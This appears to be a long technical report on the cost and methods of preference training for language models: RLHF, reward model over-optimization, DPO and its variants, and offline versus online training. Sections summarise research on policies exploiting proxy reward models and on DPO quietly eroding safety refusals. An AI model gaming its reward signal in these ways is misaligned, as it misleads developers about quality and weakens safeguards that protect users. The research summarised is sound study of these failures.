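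Training on short letters would probably fall near the lower end. Even then, a few long answers can delay a whole batch. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed, 99% of the answers were ready within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Skipping the reward model therefore saves some memory but little time. Large savings in computing come from training on existing answers.

### Why a rising score can mean worse answers

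The loop's less visible cost comes from over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how it develops. Asking people to rate the policy at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

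They then optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The proxy's score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

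Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting value by about 148.

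Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer condolence letters in the labelled pairs might usually have been better because they offered specific help. A reward model could learn that length itself is good, and the policy would then write three-page letters. The labelled pairs would include no letters that long, so no label would correct the mistake.

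Larger reward models reduced over-optimization. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same at every size while $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More labels also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger reward models predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not.

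Two other changes had less effect. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out labelling errors. Real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks better, and a policy can exploit that too. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment with human labels, in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer appeared on the other.

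### What more labels buy

Newer experiments support the general picture and show how quickly the returns to labels diminish. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve. Their theoretical model puts a ceiling on the improvement $\Delta$:

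$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further cannot raise that limit and risks over-optimization. Raising the largest useful $K$ by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

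The measured peaks closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of labels. On that curve, at $1 per label, going from 600 labels to 6,000 costs $5,400. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 costs $270,000 and improves the answers only about four-fifths as much. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten sharply. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

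Aouad and colleagues tested only part of RLHF, because they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and never trained a policy. They also collected all their labels in advance, so their results do not measure what a developer gains by labelling a policy's new answers.

Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$ if a developer trains a new reward model at each of $k$ evenly spaced points. Going from one round of labels to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran several rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.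 Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

A reward model is therefore reliable only near the answers it was trained on, and continued optimization eventually requires fresh labels. This is a second reason to buy labels in rounds; the first is that the model's typical faults change. The developer can stop early instead, but then gives up any improvement that new labels would have allowed. Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model.

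### How a reward model stretches a label budget

Within those limits, a reward model can score far more answers than people labelled to train it. Aouad and colleagues' proxies scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, about a million in all. At $1 each, human judgements of those answers would have cost more than $1 million.

Scoring answers with a reward model costs almost nothing by comparison. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read one token, so an eight-billion-parameter reward model would need about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to score a million answers of 500 tokens each. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish in under six hours, for about $11 at $2 an hour. Generating the million answers would cost far more than scoring them.

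InstructGPT shows that a reward model can be useful even when it scores only about as many answers as people have already ranked. Labellers ranked between 132,000 and 297,000 answers, based on 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the reinforcement learning stage ran for 256,000 episodes, each of which produces one answer to score. The reward model scored these answers during training, when waiting for a labeller would have stopped the run, and people did not have to read any of them.

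### Reusing public reward models

A developer can also avoid paying for labels by downloading a reward model that someone else has trained. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a free model with eight billion parameters whose makers combined human and AI labelling, did best with 84.1%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5%.

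The benchmark mostly measures whether a reward model can detect errors, such as a false claim, a failure to follow an instruction or an answer that doesn't address the question. It would show whether a model penalises a condolence letter that ignores the request, but not whether it can tell a warm letter from a stiff one.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts results in use. In the first experiment, a small model called Tulu 3 generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Across seven other tests, a reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

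The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. The researchers trained Tulu with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. A developer whose reward model already scores in that range would gain little by paying for labels to make it more accurate. The nine tests mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so the finding may not extend to tone or style.

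The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company Alibaba, also concludes that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better model after reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between score and resulting model quality among the top reward models on the original RewardBench.

One reason Malik and colleagues identified is that the reward model has to match the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did better on the benchmark than those built on Tulu, with top scores of 72.8% and 68.7% at the eight-billion-parameter size. Yet training Tulu against the Llama-based reward models gave significantly worse results than training it against Tulu-based ones. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so differences in later training were enough to cause the problem.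 Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO.

The experiments do not establish why the match matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, so a mismatched reward model might push the policy towards answers typical of another model. It may also score the policy's own answers less accurately, and such inaccuracy causes over-optimization.

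Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. A developer would start from its own model and train it on public comparisons. Malik and colleagues used two collections of comparisons, one with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and one with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets, and got the best average scores by combining them. This approach requires some computing but no new labels. However, the pairs contain other models' answers, so they cannot replace new labels once the developer's policy starts making mistakes that those models did not make.

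## Direct preference optimization: how it works and what it saves

A developer who has a set of comparisons can train the policy on them directly, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that does this with a single loss function and no reinforcement learning. For any reward function, a formula gives the policy that best meets the RLHF objective, and it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. DPO can therefore fit the policy to the labels just as RLHF fits a reward model, which takes much less computation than RLHF.

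### From the RLHF objective to one loss

The derivation has four steps. It starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, that objective equals

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

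Only the KL term depends on the policy $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose two condolence letters are equally probable under the reference model, and one scores 0.3 points higher. Under the best policy, that letter is about 20 times ($e^3$) as probable as the other when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 1.35 times as probable when $\beta$ is 1.

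The quantity $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token answers. That sum is too large to compute, so the formula for $\pi^*$ can't be used directly to train a model.

The second step solves the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

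The reward is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

In the third step, this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The resulting formula for the labeller's choice contains only probabilities a language model can compute.

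The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice, as in reward-model training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

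Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times the log-ratio the implicit reward. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, DPO therefore still contains a reward model, which is the policy measured against its reference. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. DPO also keeps Bradley-Terry's assumption that one score per answer holds for everybody.

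### A worked example

Suppose a labeller compares two short condolence notes and chooses the one that offers to take over the colleague's Thursday meetings over the one about the stages of grief. A model's log-probability for a note is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives the note's tokens. This sum is negative, and it is closer to zero for a more probable note. The table tracks both notes through training with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

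| | Start (same as reference model) | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen note | −42 | −40 | −44 |
| Log-probability of rejected note | −44 | −45 | −54 |
| Implicit reward of chosen note | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward of rejected note | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Early in training, the chosen note's log-probability has risen by 2, which gives an implicit reward of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected note's log-probability has fallen by 1, which gives a reward of −0.1. The margin between the two rewards is 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55.

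The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, raises the chosen note's probability and lowers the rejected note's. A weight between 0 and 1 scales the update according to how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.43 when the margin is 0.3, and would be 0.69 if the implicit rewards favoured the rejected note by 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make a model degenerate.

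As in the RLHF objective, a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the early log-probabilities in the table would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of only 0.20, so moving the policy further would lower the loss by less.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The last column of the table shows a weakness of the loss. Both notes have become less probable. The chosen one has fallen to about a seventh of its original probability, and the rejected one to about 1/22,000. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so it has fallen to 0.37 even though the policy is now less likely to write the note the labeller chose. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which no labeller has seen.

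Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as another warm note with a practical offer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers. To produce the catastrophic kind, the researchers asked small models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, and ran DPO on that single prompt with a single pair of words. Training a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

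In their explanation, a model stores a vector for each token and gives a high probability to tokens whose vectors match that of the current context. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with a different or opposite meaning.

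For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

The vectors $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops.

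Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose which one to label as preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests outside the training set. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

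Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer, prevented the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. If a developer has already paid $1 per label, keeping 5% raises the cost of each pair used to $20. It would be cheaper to compute each pair's score for both possible labels before buying any, then send labellers only the pairs that pass.

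This is another reason not to label pairs of nearly identical answers. Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training, since DPO has improved many models' general instruction-following. It is most dangerous where a slightly different answer could do real damage, as with requests for dangerous information.

### What DPO saves and what it leaves

DPO does not need a separate reward model or a value model, and it does not generate answers during training. The table compares it with PPO-based RLHF, using the earlier memory estimates for eight-billion-parameter models.

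| Item | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Needed | Needed |
| Separate reward model | Needed | Not needed |
| Value model | Needed | Not needed |
| Reference model | In memory throughout | In memory, or run once beforehand |
| Writing answers | Throughout training | Once, before labelling |
| Memory for the models | 288 GB | 144 GB, or 128 GB without the reference model |

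The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it over the dataset once and store one number per answer. For 50,000 pairs, that is 100,000 numbers, which fit in less than a megabyte. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says this cuts peak memory by 50%, which would require the two models to use equal amounts of memory. On the estimates above, it cuts peak memory by only 11%, because a frozen model uses far less memory than one in training.

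The larger saving is in time, because DPO generates no answers once training begins, and generating answers is usually the step that takes the most time in reinforcement learning. Training on a token takes roughly six operations per parameter, and the reference model's pass takes another two. For an eight-billion-parameter model and 50,000 pairs of 500-token answers, the total is about 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. At the GPU speed and price used earlier for scoring answers, this would take a little over two hours and cost about $4.50. Real runs are less efficient and need several attempts, but even 100 times that price would be $450.

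The labels for those pairs would still cost $50,000 to $500,000, because DPO lowers the cost of computation but not of labelling. Rafailov and colleagues' own method begins by sampling two answers to each prompt and having people compare them. DPO also still needs fresh labels.

DPO may make less use of each label. A reward model can score answers to prompts that no labeller has seen, whereas basic DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, PPO trained on extra unlabelled prompts that DPO could not use, but DPO did at least as well.

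When developers run DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that most modern DPO projects take their preferences from a strong AI model instead of people. This makes many of them cheap, but RLHF can use the same labels, so the saving does not come from DPO.

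DPO has also saved engineering work. The core of the loss takes about four lines of code, and there is no loop of interacting models to keep stable. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most openly available "aligned" models had only had supervised fine-tuning. Researchers didn't find suitable data and settings for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates, until the autumn. After that, small teams could do preference training that they couldn't do before.

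### Variants that change a cost or mend a fault

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the one that most affects labelling, because it needs only a mark of good or bad on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO gives each answer a value $v$, which training tries to raise:

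$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, and it replaces the second answer in a pair. If training raises a good letter's probability only through a shift that affects all answers, the baseline rises too and the value does not improve. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate when one kind of label is much more common.

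At the reading speed and average pay used earlier, reading alone costs the developer about $0.97 for a rating of one 300-word letter and $1.94 for a comparison of two, so the cost per letter is the same. KTO saves money only if it works with fewer answers or with ratings that users provide for free.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found some evidence that KTO can match DPO without paired answers. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on a public dataset and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to reference answers. DPO scored 60.0% when trained on pairs. KTO scored 63.1% with only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The margins of error are nearly four points either way, so it is safer to conclude only that KTO did no worse. In another test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. This matters for products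 whose users press one feedback button far more often than the other.

However, the researchers made the labels in these tests from comparison datasets, marking the preferred answer in each pair good and the other bad. Raters who see only one answer have to judge it against their own standard, and Christiano and colleagues' contractors found absolute scores harder to give than comparisons in some domains. The experiments therefore do not show how well KTO works with labels collected one answer at a time.

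Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drops the reference model and merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Its loss trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer and adds a penalty when the odds of that answer do not exceed those of the rejected one by enough. This saves a training stage but can reduce quality. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared one-stage and two-stage training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on similar training budgets. The original one-stage ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Running supervised fine-tuning first and then applying only ORPO's preference term raised the win rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Since fine-tuning is already the cheap part of the pipeline, the money saved by merging the stages does not justify the loss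 in quality.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, because the total would penalize long answers. It also requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin. Its memory advantage over DPO is small. *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can use as little memory if the developer runs the reference model separately.

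Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. Developers usually buy one label per pair, so the data contain one winner and no record of doubt, even if 45% of people would have chosen the other letter. DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, and with such one-sided labels it may keep doing so until the policy is far from the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO's remedy, a squared loss with a target:

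$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. In the worked example, the gap is 3 early in training and 8 late in training, so the IPO loss rises from 4 to 9 while the DPO loss falls. IPO would pull the late policy back toward the target gap, but it would not prevent likelihood displacement. Log-probabilities of −50 for the chosen note and −57 for the rejected one give a gap of 5 and a loss of zero, yet the chosen note is far less probable than at the start. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

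### How much the choice of variant matters

Papers that introduce variants of DPO usually report an improvement over it. Those gains tend to shrink when researchers tune every method with equal care. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. At the price estimated above, 24 runs on 50,000 pairs would cost about $110.

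On a simple task, summarising forum posts, AI judges preferred the summaries from all eight methods to reference summaries in 87% to 93% of comparisons, against 36% for supervised fine-tuning alone. On ArenaHard, a harder set of chat prompts also scored by AI, the eight-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 2.6% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO raised that to between 19.0% and 21.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The other four methods, which raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately instead of widening the gap between them, reached only 13.5% to 17.3%. KTO was not among the eight, but it also scores answers separately, so developers who already have paired answers have some reason to keep them paired.

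Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before preference training. Fine-tuning on about 10% of the 208,000 example conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score. A developer could therefore save more by buying fewer example conversations than by looking for a better loss function.

The ranking of DPO and similar methods in one project is evidently a poor guide to their ranking in the next. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics, with five runs of each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than the original. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points, but at seven billion parameters it beat DPO by 85.8% to 83.9%. KTO was about two points ahead of DPO on the smaller model and nearly four behind on the larger one. Ethayarajh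 and colleagues had found KTO 13.5 points ahead of DPO on the same mathematics test with a different model and different data.

Li's results come from mathematics, where answers can be verified, so they bear only indirectly on open-ended tasks such as letters and advice. The limited evidence on open-ended writing is consistent with them. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews in a particular customer's style. The researchers judged quality by how much the wording overlapped with real reviews, which is a crude measure.

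Lambert says of the variants that "the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data." Li similarly estimates that model size changed results by about 50 percentage points, and the choice of loss typically by about one. Lambert also gives an example of how changing the data can remove the labelling cost. Developers can take the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, such as the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Nobody compares the answers, because the developer assumes that the large model's are better. Lambert's team used this approach for Olmo 3.

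## Whether direct preference optimization matches online reinforcement learning

DPO trained on a fixed set of comparisons usually produces a worse chat model than online reinforcement learning. DPO catches up when the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them, but this brings back much of the cost it was meant to remove. Estimates of the gap range from less than one point to about 30 points, depending on the data, the starting model and the benchmark.

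### The first results and the 2024 replies

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO found that it did at least as well as PPO. In a test of summarizing forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO's. In dialogue, DPO roughly matched a much slower method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. However, the models were small, and the dialogue test did not include a well-performing PPO model.

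Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether poor tuning had held PPO back in academic comparisons. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method on Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Tuning explains little of this lead, because a separate reward model gave PPO 0.706 and DPO 0.611 even before three adjustments to PPO, including larger batches, raised its score to 0.718. The same adjustments mattered far more in programming, where badly tuned PPO had made the model worse.

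DPO's results also depended on whether the comparisons resembled the model's own answers. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues started from a model trained on general instructions. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before applying DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. They then ran four rounds in which the model generated new answers and a reward model labelled them, and the share of safe answers rose to 99.9%. The resulting model was slightly safer than PPO's but much less helpful, scoring −2.96 against 1.69 on an automatic measure.

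In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five comparison datasets and averaged the results over several kinds of benchmark. PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness, and the two methods were nearly level at following instructions.

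The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Part of that range comes from two datasets of user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Training on them made the model much less safe. Without them, the scores range from 56.2 to 61.0, a spread about seven times PPO's average lead over DPO. A developer with poor comparison data would therefore gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

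An average over coding, factual knowledge and safety can hide a difference on open-ended tasks. Ivison and colleagues found PPO 3.4 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark that corrects for length. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO's overall lead was again only 0.8 points, but PPO scored 56.0 for following instructions and DPO scored 50.4.

### What happens when the answers stay fresh

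PPO and DPO differ in their training rule and in how recently the answers they train on were generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors by varying how often DPO received new answers.

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The training set was 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, while GRPO used the scores directly.

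In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In the other versions, the latest copy of the model wrote new answers every ten steps, every five steps or every step. A step is one update of the model, based on 32 prompts.

| Training method | New answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% | 27.8 |
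| DPO | Never | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little under half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. Online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 points higher on ArenaHard, the set of harder chat prompts. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less. Online DPO scored eight points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but four points lower on ArenaHard.

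The offline model had an easier task than most models trained with DPO. Its training pairs contained its own earlier answers, and the same reward model ranked them, so its disadvantage came from those answers becoming outdated as the model changed. A public dataset would add a second mismatch because other models wrote the answers.

How often the answers need replacing depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing them every ten steps gave almost all of the gain that full online training achieved over never replacing them, but on ArenaHard it gave only about 40% of that gain. Replacing them every five steps gave at least 85% on both. Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable for chat, although it worked as well as full online training in mathematics.

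Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's biases. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing the version of each model with the best length-adjusted score. The 83.1% is therefore better evidence of how fresh and stale answers rank than of what people would prefer. The experiment also used only one starting model.

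### How much of the saving remains

Every version in this experiment needed a reward model. Offline DPO used it only once, to rank the initial answers, while online DPO has to keep running it and generating answers throughout training, which is slow. By the earlier memory estimates, online DPO and GRPO each need 160 GB for an eight-billion-parameter model, while offline DPO needs at most 144 GB.

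Online DPO still saves some computing. Each update needs less memory than in GRPO because it uses two answers per prompt instead of a whole group. A developer who refreshes the answers only every five or ten steps can also generate all the answers for each interval in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to help most with large models, but they do not report how much time it saved.

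Human labellers could not replace the reward model here. A run of 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each uses 48,000 pairs, which would cost $48,000 to $480,000 to label at $1 to $10 each. With new answers every ten steps, training would also stop 150 times, each time waiting for 320 judgements. Lanchantin's team avoided both problems by downloading a reward model, but somebody had to pay for the labels or AI judgements used to train it. A developer without a suitable public reward model would have to train one or use offline DPO, which can work without one.

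### Whether mathematics can stand in for conversation

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so training on those alone would be a cheaper way to improve conversation if the gains carried over. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether they do, using online DPO. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and scores on the two chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval scores are not directly comparable with those above because a different model, GPT-4o, was the judge.

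| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% | 61.2 |

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics alone improved its AlpacaEval score only about a seventh as much as chat training did, and chat training alone made it worse at mathematics. Yin and colleagues found far more transfer in both directions, but their model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any training could help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already follow instructions, and it could lose some of its existing ability in mathematics.

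Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and slightly improved the chat results. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that checkable rewards help on chat benchmarks because some of the prompts involve mathematics or code. The table does not show which order is best, because the two-stage runs used up to 100,000 prompts in their second stage, while the run on chat alone used 1,000. The results do suggest that a developer should not end with chat training alone if the model also has to be good at mathematics.

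### Two explanations for the online advantage

One explanation is coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the answers the model might write. DPO can raise the probability of an answer nobody has judged without increasing the training loss, as with likelihood displacement.

Xu and colleagues give a minimal example. Suppose there are only three possible condolence letters. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, which is nonsense. The dataset contains one label, which prefers the first letter to the second. DPO's loss is then

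$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the first and second letters. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A policy that writes the good letter 10% of the time and nonsense 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss.

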